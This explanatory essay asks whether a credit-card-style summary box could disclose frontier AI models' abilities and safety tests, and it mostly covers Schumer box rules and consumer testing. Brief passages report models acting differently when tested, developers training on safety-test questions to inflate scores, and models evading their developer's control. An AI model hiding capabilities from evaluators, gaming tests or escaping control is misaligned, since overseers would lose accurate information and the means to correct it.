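# Would a one-page summary box like the credit card "Schumer box" work for frontier AI?

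## What a summary box is and how it could work for AI

A Schumer box is the table of interest rates and fees that US law requires with credit card applications and offers. It is named after Chuck Schumer, who as a congressman in 1988 wrote the amendment that added it to the Truth in Lending Act (TILA), the 1968 US law on disclosing the cost of credit. The Schumer box and the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packages are both summary boxes, short tables whose rows, wording and layout follow a fixed rule so that buyers can compare products. Companies, researchers and government bodies have suggested summary boxes for AI, often calling them "AI nutrition labels". A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The question is whether users and regulators could learn from one page what such a model can do, how it fails and how its developer tested it for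 safety.

A one-page summary box would probably work in part for frontier AI, and better for some readers than for others. It could list a few everyday facts about a model, such as its price, intended uses and error rate, which professional buyers could use to compare models. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash is much less likely to use them. Dangerous abilities and safety test results are harder to fit in a row, because the same figure can mean different things depending on who ran the test and how. For regulators, the page could serve as a standard cover sheet for a longer file, but it could hardly replace that file.

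A card offer sent by mail has the box on one of its pages. Capital One's *What is a Schumer box?* divides the box into a section on interest rates and charges, followed by one on fees. The most prominent figure is the annual percentage rate (APR) for purchases, the yearly interest rate that lenders must calculate by a method set in law. Regulation Z, the federal rules that carry out TILA, requires at least 16-point type for this figure and bold type for the main rates and fees. TIME's *What is a Schumer Box and How Do You Read It?* explains that the box often sits behind a link online, with a label such as "rates and fees". An issuer that uses such a link must make sure that applicants cannot bypass the table before they submit the form, but need not confirm that anyone has read it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the rule, *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card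 applications and solicitations*.

### Models, evaluations and system cards

A model is the program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It consists largely of numbers that the developer adjusts by training on data, and those numbers determine how the program turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report is a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models.

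Laws need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, bases its threshold on the computing power used in training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text reproduced in the public archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. A developer can estimate that number before the model exists, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Somebody has to run tests to find that out.

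In the AI field, such a test is called an evaluation. An evaluator might give a model several hundred questions with known answers and count how many it answers correctly. An evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score is called a benchmark. Other evaluations test a model's conduct, such as whether it will help with a crime, or its dangerous skills, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network.

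Developers report the results in a system card, a long document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, uses "model card" only for documents about a single model and "system card" for those about a whole product, which may combine several models. In practice the two names overlap. NTIA complains that the cards' contents differ so much between developers that readers cannot easily compare them, and one remedy it considers is a short label in standard form. Official templates are still at an early stage. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a first public draft for the US standards agency NIST.

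### Who would read it

Ordinary users choose among a few chatbots, often free ones, and mostly want to know whether they can rely on an answer. Business buyers have more at stake and more time. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a model may spend weeks comparing several, and may use software for some of that work. *Position* (2026), a paper on shared technical formats for AI governance, therefore proposes a label in the form of a file that purchasing systems and regulators' software can read and check.

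Journalists and researchers can check the figures and use them to rank companies, even if they aren't choosing a product. Regulators have to decide whether a model, or the company behind it, needs a closer look. NTIA also counts people affected by an AI system they don't use as an audience. A job applicant screened by an employer's software is one example.

These readers need different information. A user has little need to know whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, but a regulator may need to know that before anything else, along with details that would be unwise to publish.

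### Three ways a box can do good

A summary box is a mandated disclosure, meaning that the law requires a seller to give buyers or the public specified information. This is less demanding than a safety standard, which requires a company to make particular changes to its product. A company can comply with a disclosure rule without changing its product, so any improvement depends on how people react to the information.

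The usual argument for such a rule is that the seller knows more than the buyer and has different interests. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure, note that even then a law might in theory be unnecessary. If buyers assumed the worst about every missing figure, sellers with anything better would publish theirs voluntarily. But buyers can only be suspicious of a missing figure if they know it is missing, and few chatbot users know which tests a developer could have run. A table with fixed rows helps because an empty row is easy to spot.

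Most people expect a summary box to work by helping readers choose better. An applicant sees that one card charges 29% and another 19%, and takes the cheaper one. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of disclosure laws in the United States, argues that this happens only when information fits into the way people already make decisions. Readers have to understand it and see its value for their own goals. It has to reach them in a usable format when and where they decide, as a hygiene grade does in a restaurant window. They also need real alternatives, so a worker who cannot easily change jobs gains little from a label on the chemicals in the workshop.

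None of this is assured for AI. A card applicant has a form to fill in, but a chatbot user may have made the choice long ago by installing an app, or an employer may have made it for them. People can compare an APR with the rate on a car loan, but few could say what counts as a good score on a programming benchmark. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that disclosure creates little pressure if every developer does the same thing. The paper is about training data, and it gives the example that all models good at news writing might need copyrighted material in training, which would leave a reader who objects to that with no alternative.

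A label can also change what people choose without doing any good. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. In their example, shoppers use the nutrition panel to buy cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, though the panel was meant to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness. Someone who picks a chatbot for its mathematics score and then asks it about drug doses makes the same kind of mistake.

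Sellers may improve the product because the figure will be public. One way this can happen is that customers change what they buy, and the seller notices and responds. This requires that the loss matter to the seller, and that the seller be able to tell why customers left and change the product in reasonable time. Fung and colleagues give car makers as a slow case, with a design cycle of three to four years. AI developers release new versions much faster, so speed, at least, should not be the obstacle.

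A company may also act before its customers do, because it expects a bad figure to cost it sales or embarrass it. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. They suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is looking, and they ask whether the effect will last once sellers find out. So the box does not strictly need an attentive public, as long as sellers believe the public is paying attention. But its rows must cover the things that matter, because sellers have an incentive to improve the qualities that buyers can observe and neglect the rest. The easiest way to improve a figure must also be to improve the product. A developer that trains a model on the questions in a safety test, for example, can raise its score without making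 it any safer.

Finally, officials and experts can use the data on everyone's behalf. A journalist could rank the models, a university laboratory could repeat a test, or an agency could open an inquiry. Shen and colleagues recommend this approach for training data. They argue that full disclosures would overwhelm consumers, so the law should help journalists, academics and nonprofits translate them.

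Experts can cope with jargon, but one page gives them little to work on. Sunstein (2010), in *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools*, a White House memorandum to federal agencies, distinguishes summary disclosure, for people at the moment of decision, from full disclosure, for groups with the technical skill to analyse and repackage the data. He thinks the two may well complement each other. Combining them gives layered disclosure, in which a short summary links to a fuller document and sometimes to a confidential file for officials. Somebody still needs the money, skill and independence to do the analysis. A regulator also needs the legal power to demand more information or delay a release. Otherwise, it can do little when it learns of a failed safety test.

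However a summary box is meant to help, its figures have to be true. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast claims that an outsider can verify, such as a car's fuel economy, with claims that nobody can realistically check, such as a doctor's opinion that a patient is ideally suited to a clinical trial. The law can still require the doctor to disclose a conflict of interest, like a referral fee. An AI box might similarly include a row showing who ran each test and who paid for it. Even a box with accurate figures could mislead. Sunstein warns that any summary of complex material may give one aspect undue prominence and draw attention away from what matters most.

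### Where a model differs from a credit card

The figures in a Schumer box describe terms that the bank itself has set. If the bank decides to charge 24%, it prints 24%, and the contract binds it to that rate until it validly changes the terms. An AI company doesn't set the rate at which its model makes mistakes, so someone has to measure it. The result depends on which questions the tester picks, how the tester words them and how much computing power the model may use on each answer, so two honest testers can get different figures. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

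The contrast is not absolute. What a cardholder pays also depends on the cardholder's own behaviour, such as paying late or carrying a balance. And some facts about a model are terms that the company sets, including the price, the permitted uses and how long the company keeps a user's conversations. Those would go into a box without much trouble, but they are not the facts that make people want a box for frontier AI.

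The other large difference is who is harmed by a bad choice. Someone who picks an expensive credit card pays the higher charges themselves. Some AI harms also fall on the person who chose the model. A user who relies on an invented legal citation or faulty code suffers the consequences, so they have a reason to look for a model that makes fewer such errors.

Other harms fall on people who had no part in the choice. Bengio and colleagues describe how people use AI to generate non-consensual intimate imagery and content for scams, fraud and blackmail. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or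 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

A user gains almost nothing personally by avoiding a model that could help a stranger build a weapon, and a high figure in that row would attract a would-be attacker. Better choices by individual readers therefore offer little protection against harm to others, although a business buyer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may care more. Disclosure rules have addressed this kind of harm before, by requiring American factories to report their toxic pollution. People who live near a factory can read its reports and put pressure on it, even if they have never bought anything from it. But the people at risk from a frontier model could be anywhere, so in practice the press, legislators and regulators would have to act for them.

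Some of the information they would need is also unsafe to publish. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where public safety or national security requires it, and requires the largest ones to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of certain risk assessments.

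## How the credit card box is built

The APR is twenty years older than the box. In 1968, TILA required lenders to state the cost of credit both as a dollar amount, called the finance charge, and as a yearly percentage, the APR. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the detailed rules, issued the first version of Regulation Z in January 1969. The Board's *Supplement I to Regulation Z* (1969) gave the formula for ordinary loans. A lender had to calculate the rate for one payment period, multiply it by the number of periods in a year, and state the result to at least the nearest quarter of a percentage point.

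For credit cards, these figures came too late to help people shop around. Issuers only had to provide them before the first transaction on the account, when the customer had usually already applied and received the card. The Fair Credit and Charge Card Disclosure Act of 1988 required issuers to disclose the main costs with the application. It covered offers by mail and telephone, as well as forms that anyone could pick up, for example at a bank counter. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending; Credit and Charge Card Disclosures* (1989) turned the Act into rules, which issuers had to follow for most offers from the end of August 1989.

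The first table dealt mainly with purchases. It had rows for the purchase APR, the annual fee, any minimum or transaction charge, the grace period (the time a customer has to pay for purchases without owing interest) and the name of the method for calculating the balance. Issuers could put fees for cash advances, late payments and exceeding the credit limit either in the table or elsewhere. The Board published model forms and told issuers to make their tables substantially similar to these, but it set no type size and did not say where in a mailing the table had to go.

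Some issuers took advantage of that freedom as their tables grew longer. By 2000, a single card might have an introductory rate, a standard rate, separate rates for cash advances and balance transfers (debts moved from another card), and one or more penalty rates for late payment. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2000) describes how some issuers shrank the type to fit the longer table. The table could also appear on the back of the application or the last page of the mailing, while the advertising in the same envelope might show a low introductory rate in large print and leave out the rate that followed it.

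Eleven years after the first table, the Board required at least 18-point type for the purchase APR. It treated 12-point type as large enough for the rest and warned that anything below 8 points would probably be too small. Banks objected that bold type or italics would be enough. The Board also added the APRs for cash advances and balance transfers to the table. To reduce clutter, it moved the explanation of penalty rates out of the table and left only the rate. A few industry commenters warned that readers might overlook an explanation outside the table.

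They were right. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2009), a redesign that drew on consumer tests, moved the explanation back into the table because many people had missed it. It also required the table to include fees for late payments, cash advances and balance transfers. The Board removed details that few people used when choosing a card, such as the name of the method for calculating the balance and the margin that a bank adds to a market interest rate. It reduced the type size of the purchase APR from 18 points to 16, since nothing in the tests suggested that the figure needed 18 to stand out from 10-point text. The new table became compulsory in July 2010. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since taken over Regulation Z, and the rules for the box are now in section 1026.60.

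In *Opening Schumer's Box*, a legal history of these reforms, Harvey (2014) argues that they largely failed because they ignored how much consumers differ. Harvey would let issuers use data on customers' race, gender and other characteristics to make disclosure work better. Tailored tables might suit some readers, but if each issuer designed its own, a customer comparing two offers might not find the same rows in both.

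### The rows today

The table below goes through the rows in the CFPB's current rule for credit cards.

| Row | What the issuer has to enter |
|---|---|
| APR for purchases | The yearly rate, plus any introductory rate, how long it lasts and the rate that follows |
| APR for balance transfers | The yearly rate on debt moved from another card |
| APR for cash advances | The yearly rate on cash borrowed with the card |
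| Penalty APR and when it applies | The higher rate, the events that trigger it and how long it lasts |
| How to avoid paying interest on purchases | The grace period and its conditions. The heading changes to "Paying interest" if some purchases have no grace period |
| Minimum interest charge | The smallest amount of interest in a billing period, if it is above a threshold that started at $1 and rises with inflation |
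| CFPB website | The address of the agency's advice on choosing and using cards |
| Annual and set-up fees | The amount, how often the customer pays it and the yearly total, with one-time fees marked as such |
| Available credit | What remains of the lowest credit limit after compulsory fees or a deposit, if these use up 15% or more of it |
| Transaction fees | Charges for purchases, including foreign ones, and for cash advances and balance transfers |
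| Penalty fees | Charges for late payments, returned payments and exceeding the credit limit |
| Required insurance | The cost of any insurance or debt cancellation cover that the customer has to buy with the card |

The pricing table for the Goodyear credit card shows how an issuer fills in some of these rows. The APR is 28.49% for purchases and 29.95% for cash advances, and both vary with the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending. A customer who owes any interest pays at least $2. There is no annual fee. A cash advance costs $10 or 5% of the amount, whichever is greater, and a late payment costs up to $40.

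An issuer may leave out a row that does not apply, such as the foreign transaction fee on a card that has none. The grace period is an exception, because an issuer that offers none must say so. The available credit row is for cards aimed at people with poor credit records. The Federal Reserve Board gives the example of a card with a $250 limit whose opening fees leave the customer less than $100 to spend. People had complained to regulators that they found this out only after applying.

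The rule also limits how much an issuer may explain. If a rate is variable, the issuer names the type of index, such as the prime rate, but may not add the index's current value, the issuer's margin or any upper limit on the rate. If a contract imposes the penalty rate on anyone who fails to pay by 5 p.m. Eastern Time on the due date, the issuer should write "make a late payment". This wording is less precise, but the full terms are available outside the table.

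Other provisions stop issuers from choosing a flattering figure. If the rate depends on the applicant's credit record and could be 9.99%, 12.99% or 17.99%, the CFPB allows the issuer to list all three rates or print the range, but not to print only the lowest. The issuer also may not enter 0% for a "no interest" promotion if the customer could end up owing interest for the promotional period.

### Layout, placement and timing

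The CFPB's *§ 1026.5 General disclosure requirements* sets a minimum of 10-point type for the table, except for the purchase APR, which is larger. In the model forms, the main figure generally comes first in its row, so the rates and fees line up in a column that readers can scan.

Issuers have some freedom in how they order the rows. The Federal Reserve's *G-10(A) Applications and Solicitations Model Form (Credit Cards)* (2007), a draft for the redesign, started with the purchase APR, followed by the rates for balance transfers and cash advances. Consumer groups wanted the Board to make the order of its forms compulsory, but it refused because cards differ in their terms. It also let issuers merge rows that have the same rate. Issuers may not add their own material to the table, so advertising and further explanation must go outside it. A few items, including the name of the balance method,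 go directly beneath the table.

On paper, the box must be in a prominent place, such as on the same page as the application form or on another page that the form clearly refers to. Online, the CFPB requires the box to be close to the application. For example, it can appear automatically with the form or just above the submit button. Mailing a paper copy to someone who applies from a home computer does not meet the requirement, because the box has to come with the application.

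An issuer must include the box when it mails people applications or preapproved offers they didn't ask for, but it doesn't have to when a customer requests an application, even in response to the issuer's own invitation. An issuer that phones people to offer them a card generally has to read out the main terms. It can send them in writing afterwards instead if the card has no annual or opening fee, or if the customer can still reject the account without paying.

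The rule is looser for forms on a counter or in a magazine. The issuer can print the table with a date, or it can state that the card has costs and give a telephone number for details. If it leaves out the table, it cannot advertise "no annual fee" or "low interest rate" on the form.

A mailed box must be accurate on the day it is mailed, and an online box when someone views it. A variable rate counts as accurate if it applied at some point in the previous 60 days for mail, or 30 days online. Before the first transaction, the customer normally receives a second, similar table with the terms of the actual account. Customers who have not used the account can still reject it and owe no fees.

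### One card, two rates

The calculation of a card's APR starts from the periodic rate, which is the rate that the issuer applies in each period, usually a day or a month. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.14 Determination of annual percentage rate*, the issuer multiplies this by the number of periods in a year. A card that charges 1.75% a month has an APR of

1.75% × 12 = 21%.

The stated rate may differ from the exact one by up to one-eighth of a percentage point. For instance, an APR of 14.33333% can appear as 14.3% but not as 14.2%.

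This method ignores compounding. The rule lets issuers charge interest on unpaid interest where other laws allow it. If no payments are made, a debt that grows by 1.75% a month will be about 23.1% larger after a year, even without late fees. The APR in the box also leaves out other fees, which can matter much more than compounding.

Suppose that a customer with this card takes a $200 cash advance on the first day of the month and pays a $10 fee, which is also what Goodyear's terms would produce. The customer has no other debt on the card. An older method of calculating the rate includes the fee:

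- Interest for the month: $200 × 1.75% = $3.50
- Total charges: $3.50 + $10 = $13.50
- Charges as a share of the loan: $13.50 ÷ $200 = 6.75%
- Yearly rate: 6.75% × 12 = 81%

Regulators call this the effective APR. It follows the formula for revolving credit in *15 USC 1606*, the section of TILA that defines the APR. The formula divides the total finance charge for a period by the amount on which the lender based the charge. The CFPB's *Appendix F to Part 1026* gives a similar example, in which a 3% fee on a $100 advance at 1.5% a month produces an annual rate of 54%.

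The two rates differ so much because the 21% covers only interest, while the 81% also includes a one-time fee, counted as though the customer paid it every month. A customer who kept the $200 for a year and paid the interest each month would pay $42 in interest and the $10 fee, for a total of $52, or 26% of the loan. But the 21% rate understates the cost for someone who repays after one month, because they pay $13.50 to borrow $200.

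The effective APR also depends on what the customer does. If the customer takes the $100 advance in the CFPB's example halfway through the month, they owe half as much interest by the end of the month, and the effective APR falls from 54% to 45%. When an issuer mails an offer, it cannot know how the customer will use the card, so the effective APR appeared on monthly statements, where the issuer could calculate it from charges the customer had already incurred.

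The Federal Reserve Board abolished this requirement for credit cards in 2009, after most people in its tests misunderstood the figure. The Board also argued that customers could not compare the effective APR on a statement with the ordinary APR in another bank's offer, and that one month's figure was a poor guide to the next. Consumer groups opposed the change. The Board acknowledged that the "sticker shock" of a figure like 81% might benefit customers and might discourage banks from relying on fees. But it decided that customers would be better served by totals of interest and fees in dollars, for the month and the year to date. Today only lenders offering credit lines secured by a home may use the effective APR, and they are not required to.

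The ordinary APR is easier to state in advance, but I would not call it the more accurate of the two, because a bank can keep it low and charge more in fees. The reader then has to combine several rows to see what the card will cost.

### Enforcement and the contract

The CFPB enforces the box requirements for the largest banks, and other federal regulators cover smaller banks, credit unions and most other lenders. Cardholders can also sue, but the Federal Reserve Board explains that under the 1988 Act an issuer is liable for errors in an application or offer only to a cardholder who has paid an annual or membership fee or used the card.

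Under TILA's civil liability section, a cardholder who wins an individual case can recover any actual loss plus an extra sum of twice the finance charge, but at least $500 and at most $5,000. In a class action, the extra sum cannot exceed $1 million or 1% of the issuer's net worth, whichever is less. That is not much for a large bank, so action by a regulator may be the greater deterrent. The Act also has criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

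According to the CFPB, an issuer that relied in good faith on faulty calculation software does not break the rule if it took reasonable steps to check the software beforehand, stops using it for disclosures once it discovers the error, and notifies the agency in writing.

The entries work as promises because, under the CFPB's general requirements, they must reflect the terms that legally bind the bank and the cardholder at the time. A bank that prints a 21% interest rate in the box and 24% in the contract breaks the rule, and an examiner can discover this by comparing the two documents.

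The box does not cap that rate. Regulation Z "does not govern charges for consumer credit" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007), although separate rules from 2009 restrict later increases. The promise also has exceptions, most of which the issuer must include in the box. A variable rate can rise with the prime rate, and a late payment can trigger the penalty rate. An issuer may call a rate "fixed" only if it will not rise during a stated period or, if the issuer states no period, while the account is open.

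### What makes the APR suit a box

Four properties make the APR suitable for a summary box, and they are also a test for any figure proposed for an AI box.

The law requires every card issuer to use the same formula. The 21% and the 81% describe the same card in the same month, so if each bank could choose its own method, a customer might pick the more expensive card because its issuer used a formula that produced a lower percentage.

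The APR is always given in percent per year. Few people could tell at a glance that 1.75% a month is cheaper than 0.06% a day, but the comparison is easy when the rates are written as APRs of 21% and 21.9%.

The issuer also knows the figure when it makes the offer, because it sets the rate itself. It did not know the effective APR at that point. When the rate depends on the applicant's credit record, the issuer can give the ordinary APR only as a range, such as 9.99% to 17.99%, and the customer does not learn the exact rate until the bank has made its decision.

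Finally, readers can use the APR to estimate their own costs. Someone who expects to owe $1,000 for a year can work out that a 29% card will cost about $80 more in interest than a 21% card. The balance method also affected costs, but customers could not turn its name into a dollar amount, and the Board moved it out of the table. The APR is of little use to people who pay their whole bill every month, because they usually owe no interest on purchases. They would do better to look at the annual fee.

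## Whether people notice and understand what the box says

An APR can help people estimate a card's cost only if they find it and know what it means. Before it redesigned the box in 2009, the Federal Reserve Board tested whether people could do this. Starting in 2006, it paid a research company, Macro International, to run focus groups, interviews and finally an experiment. This work and later studies suggest that most people can find the largest figure in the box, but that many miss the figures further down and most cannot tell whether a rate is high.

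### What the interviews changed

In the interviews, one or two people at a time read a form and said aloud what they noticed and what confused them. *Designing Disclosures to Inform Consumer Financial Decisionmaking*, Hogarth and Merry's 2011 article on the lessons of the Board's testing, describes rounds of seven to ten interviews, with a new version of the form after each round. These interviews can show why someone makes a mistake, but they include too few people to measure how common it is.

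Some consumers thought that "default rate" meant the normal rate, like the default setting on a computer. Issuers used the term for the penalty APR, and the Federal Reserve Board made them use "penalty APR" instead because people understood it better. Others thought that the "grace period" was extra time to pay after the due date. The Board replaced that heading with "How to avoid paying interest on purchases", which is longer but makes the row's purpose clear.

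GAO (2006), the audit office of the US Congress, had found similar confusion when it tested the older disclosures with 12 cardholders. Almost all of them had trouble finding and explaining the grace period, and many thought it referred to the end of the introductory rate. Most found the rule for calculating the cash advance fee but still got the fee wrong, usually because they overlooked the minimum charge. On a card that charges $10 or 5%, whichever is greater, they would have expected to pay $5 on a $100 advance instead of $10.

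People had less trouble with the layout. Early in the testing, they looked for the Schumer box because they knew it from other card offers, so the Board kept the table. By then, issuers had been printing it for well over a decade. People would have no such familiarity with an AI box when it was first introduced.

Standard wording can also mislead. Hogarth and Merry give an example from a privacy notice that the Board and other agencies designed for banks. One column was headed "Can you limit this sharing?" Banks that shared no customer data answered "No", since there was nothing to limit. People who wanted privacy then judged these banks less favourably than banks that shared data but let customers opt out. More people understood the notice after the designers changed the answer to "We don't share". An AI box could create the same problem if it included a line on whether users can stop a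 company from training on their conversations, because a company that never trains on them might also answer "No".

### The shopping mall experiment

The interviews left several layout questions open. For example, banks wanted to merge rows to save space, but the Board worried that readers would then miss figures. Macro International's *Design and Testing of Effective Truth in Lending Disclosures* (2008) reports an experiment on these questions with 1,022 people in shopping malls in seven US cities. All had a credit card, made their household's decisions about cards and could read English. Each received $5 for an interview of about 15 minutes.

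An interviewer handed each person one of eight versions of a box from an invented bank, with instructions to look it over as they would if it had come with a card offer. They then answered questions about it, apparently with the box still in front of them.

The designers made eight versions of the box, covering every combination of three choices: whether to merge some rows, whether to add pointers from one row to another, and whether to put two of the penalty fees on the front or the back of the page. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of each choice separately.

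| Change to the box | What people had to find | Correct with the change | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalty fees moved to the back | Fee for exceeding the credit limit | 40.6% | 68.7% |
| Two APRs merged into one row | APR for balance transfers | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| Two penalty fees merged into one row | Fee for exceeding the credit limit | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Pointers from APRs to transaction fees | Fee for a $2,000 balance transfer | 62.7% | 61.8% |
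| Pointers from penalty fees to the penalty APR | Penalty APR | 54.5% | 50.0% |

The percentages come from a statistical model, but the raw results were very close to them. Only the first difference was statistically significant.

The share of people who could identify the over-limit fee fell by 28 percentage points when the fee was on the back, despite an instruction at the bottom of the front to turn the page over. The Board was adding rows to the box at the time, and it knew that the last ones might no longer fit on the front. Adding even a useful row therefore has a drawback, because it may push another row onto the back. If an AI box had its safety results on a second page, many readers would probably never see them.

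But people did not always find figures that were on the front. The penalty APR of 31.99% had its own row there in all eight versions, yet only about half of the participants gave it when interviewers asked what rate they would pay on new purchases after exceeding the credit limit. To answer correctly, they had to realise that exceeding the limit could raise their rate as well as trigger a fee. Many people in the earlier interviews had not realised this either.

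The pointers were meant to help people make such connections, and in the interviews they had seemed to work. In the larger experiment, pointers to the transaction fees made almost no difference. Pointers to the penalty APR may have helped when all the penalty fees were on the front, where 59.2% of people found the rate with a pointer and 46.5% without one. They didn't help when two of the fees were on the back. This difference between front and back just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

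Merging rows lowered the scores by about five points in both comparisons. The experiment could not rule out chance here either.

Each person in the experiment saw only one box, so Macro International measured whether people could look up a figure, but not whether they could compare two cards. Nobody received the old box or an ordinary block of text, so the results cannot show how much the new table improved on either.

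### When more figures make a page harder to read

The same people then received a mock monthly statement. Half of the versions included the effective APR, which combines interest and fees in one yearly rate. The researchers called it the "fee-inclusive APR" because interviewees had found that label clearer. For cash advances, the ordinary APR on the statement was 21.99%, and $12 in fees brought the fee-inclusive APR to 61.60%.

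Interviewers pointed to the 61.60% and asked what figure would appear there the next month if the customer took no more cash advances but still owed money on the earlier ones. The correct answer was 21.99%, because there would be no new fees. Only 35 of 511 people, or 6.8%, got this right, while 39.3% thought the figure would stay at 61.60% and 31.9% said they didn't know.

Someone could get this hard question wrong and still learn from the 61.60% that the cash advances had been expensive. A second result is stronger evidence against the fee-inclusive APR. When interviewers asked what interest rate the card charged on cash advances, 66.6% of people answered correctly if the statement showed only the ordinary APR, but 53.4% did if it showed both rates. Of those who saw both, 8.4% gave the fee-inclusive rate by mistake.

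A composite figure can make a simpler one harder to understand, even when both are correct. An overall safety score for an AI model might have the same effect if it appeared next to an error rate. Readers could mistake one for the other, and few would know why the score had gone up or down.

Adding ordinary figures can also make people less likely to take in others. Some statements included a small table of upcoming changes to the account. The table raised the share of people who could give the new purchase rate from 3.5% to only 7.2%, and reduced the share who could give the current rate for cash advances from 62.4% to 57.6%.

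The best layout depended on what people were looking for. When the statement grouped transactions by type, 53.6% of people could say how many fees the customer had paid, compared with 28.1% when it listed everything by date. But the list by date made it easier to see which fee belonged to which cash advance. Among people who had found the first advance, 91.9% could identify its fee in the list by date and 80.9% in the grouped list. The experiment's figures contradict Hogarth and Merry's statement that grouping transactions made no difference to understanding.

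The Board also tested an explanation it had considered adding to the Schumer box. Banks usually applied a customer's payment to the debt with the lowest rate first, which left the more expensive debt to build up interest. Macro International tested three versions of an explanation of this practice. The share of people who answered three questions about it correctly rose only from 17.7% to 22.9%. About a fifth of those who had answered correctly before reading the explanation gave at least one wrong answer afterward.

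The Board decided to restrict the practice instead. Congress went further in the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which generally requires card issuers to apply any payment above the minimum to the debt with the highest rate first. Cardholders no longer have to understand the old practice to avoid its cost. Hogarth and Merry conclude more generally that when a disclosure fails, the remedy may be a different kind of rule.

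### Knowing whether a rate is high

Someone who correctly reads an APR of 18% may still not know whether other cards are cheaper. Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2019) tested this in two experiments in *Helping consumers to evaluate annual percentage rates (APR) on credit cards*. In the first, 170 people recruited online saw a standard card disclosure with a purchase APR of 11.99%, 17.99%, 23.99% or 29.99%, and could look back at it at any time. When asked for the APR, 86.5% gave the exact figure and 97.1% came within one percentage point.

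They then estimated what share of other card offers had a lower APR. The researchers compared these estimates with about 6,100 offers that American households had received by mail. The card at 17.99% was more expensive than 84% of those offers, but people who saw it estimated 36.1% on average. Participants also thought the two more expensive cards were much better deals than they were. People who had read the APR correctly made no better estimates than people who had not.

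In the second experiment, 354 students and online participants saw a card with an APR of 18.99%, which made it more expensive than 85.6% of offers. Some saw only the standard disclosure, while the others also saw one of four graphs showing the distribution of rates on the market and where this card's rate fell. One was a histogram, a chart whose bars show how many offers fall into each range of rates.

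Without a graph, people thought on average that the card was more expensive than 38.9% of offers. The average estimate was 53.0% with the histogram and 56.3% with a pie chart. Only the histogram made people less interested in the card, lowering their average interest from 2.96 to 2.38 on a seven-point scale. When people could choose among the graphs, they preferred the pie chart, so asking readers which design they like may not be a good way to find the one that works.

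The graphs still left people far from the right answer, although each one marked the card's position. Chin and Bruine de Bruin also note that the choices were hypothetical and that card issuers might find ways to weaken a graph's effect. The Board had tried a similar graphic for home loans, which showed a loan's APR next to the rates for borrowers with excellent credit. About half of the people in its mortgage tests had contacted only one lender or broker for their own loan, so they had no other offer to compare. Even with the graphic, people had difficulty understanding the APR.

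An AI box would need this kind of context too. If it gave an error rate of 10%, users might read the figure correctly but not know whether competing models made half or twice as many errors. Showing the range of error rates across competing models could help, but somebody would have to choose which models to include and update the range as new ones came out.

### Who reads the box without being asked

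All of these tests probably make the box look more effective than it is in everyday use. The researchers put a document in front of people, gave most of them money or course credit, and asked them to find things in it. Hogarth and Merry acknowledge that better results under these conditions may not lead to better decisions elsewhere. Someone who gets a real card offer may be in a hurry or never open the envelope.

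The best figures on this come from a national survey, sponsored by the Federal Reserve Board in May 2004, that asked cardholders what they usually did with card offers they received by mail. Durkin's *Credit Card Disclosures, Solicitations, and Privacy Notices* reports that about 55% said they threw the offers away, 34% opened them and glanced at them, and only 10% looked more carefully. About two-thirds of those who opened them, or roughly three in ten of all cardholders who received offers, looked for particular information, mostly about prices.

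These figures cover everyone who received an offer, and most of them were probably not looking for a card. People who go on to apply have more reason to read the terms. The survey offers some support for this, because people who owed at least $4,500 on their cards were more likely to open the offers than people who owed nothing (53% against 41%). Opening was also more common among people who received one offer a month than among those who received six or more (72% against 37%).

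Evidence on people who took out a card is mixed. In a second survey, from January 2005, Durkin found that most people with a new account said they had read the opening disclosures at least somewhat carefully, though some may have been thinking of the table in the original offer. But 54% of the 112 cardholders GAO interviewed said they read the disclosures that came with a new card not very closely or not at all. Many blamed the length and complexity of the documents, and some saw little point in reading terms that the issuer could change at any time. Both findings rely on self-reports, and neither separates the box from the other paperwork.

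A seller's statements can also affect what people look for. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, posted a summary of three experiments that tracked people's eyes as they read home-loan forms. People who had heard that a loan was at 4% looked for confirmation of that rate but not for signs that it could change. Better forms reduced the problem, but less so when the experimenter distracted people with conversation.

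The evidence on online applications is less direct. The American Marketing Association's *Do Minimum Payment Warnings Help Consumers?* reports that cardholders who pay online rarely view warnings about paying only the minimum. These cardholders may behave differently from applicants. Hogarth and Merry note that many people click "I agree" without reading the terms in full, and that getting them to notice and open a link can be as hard as getting them to read a paper form. Online card applications often put the Schumer box behind such a link. Most people would also come across an AI box on a screen, but the Board developed nearly all of its tested forms for paper.

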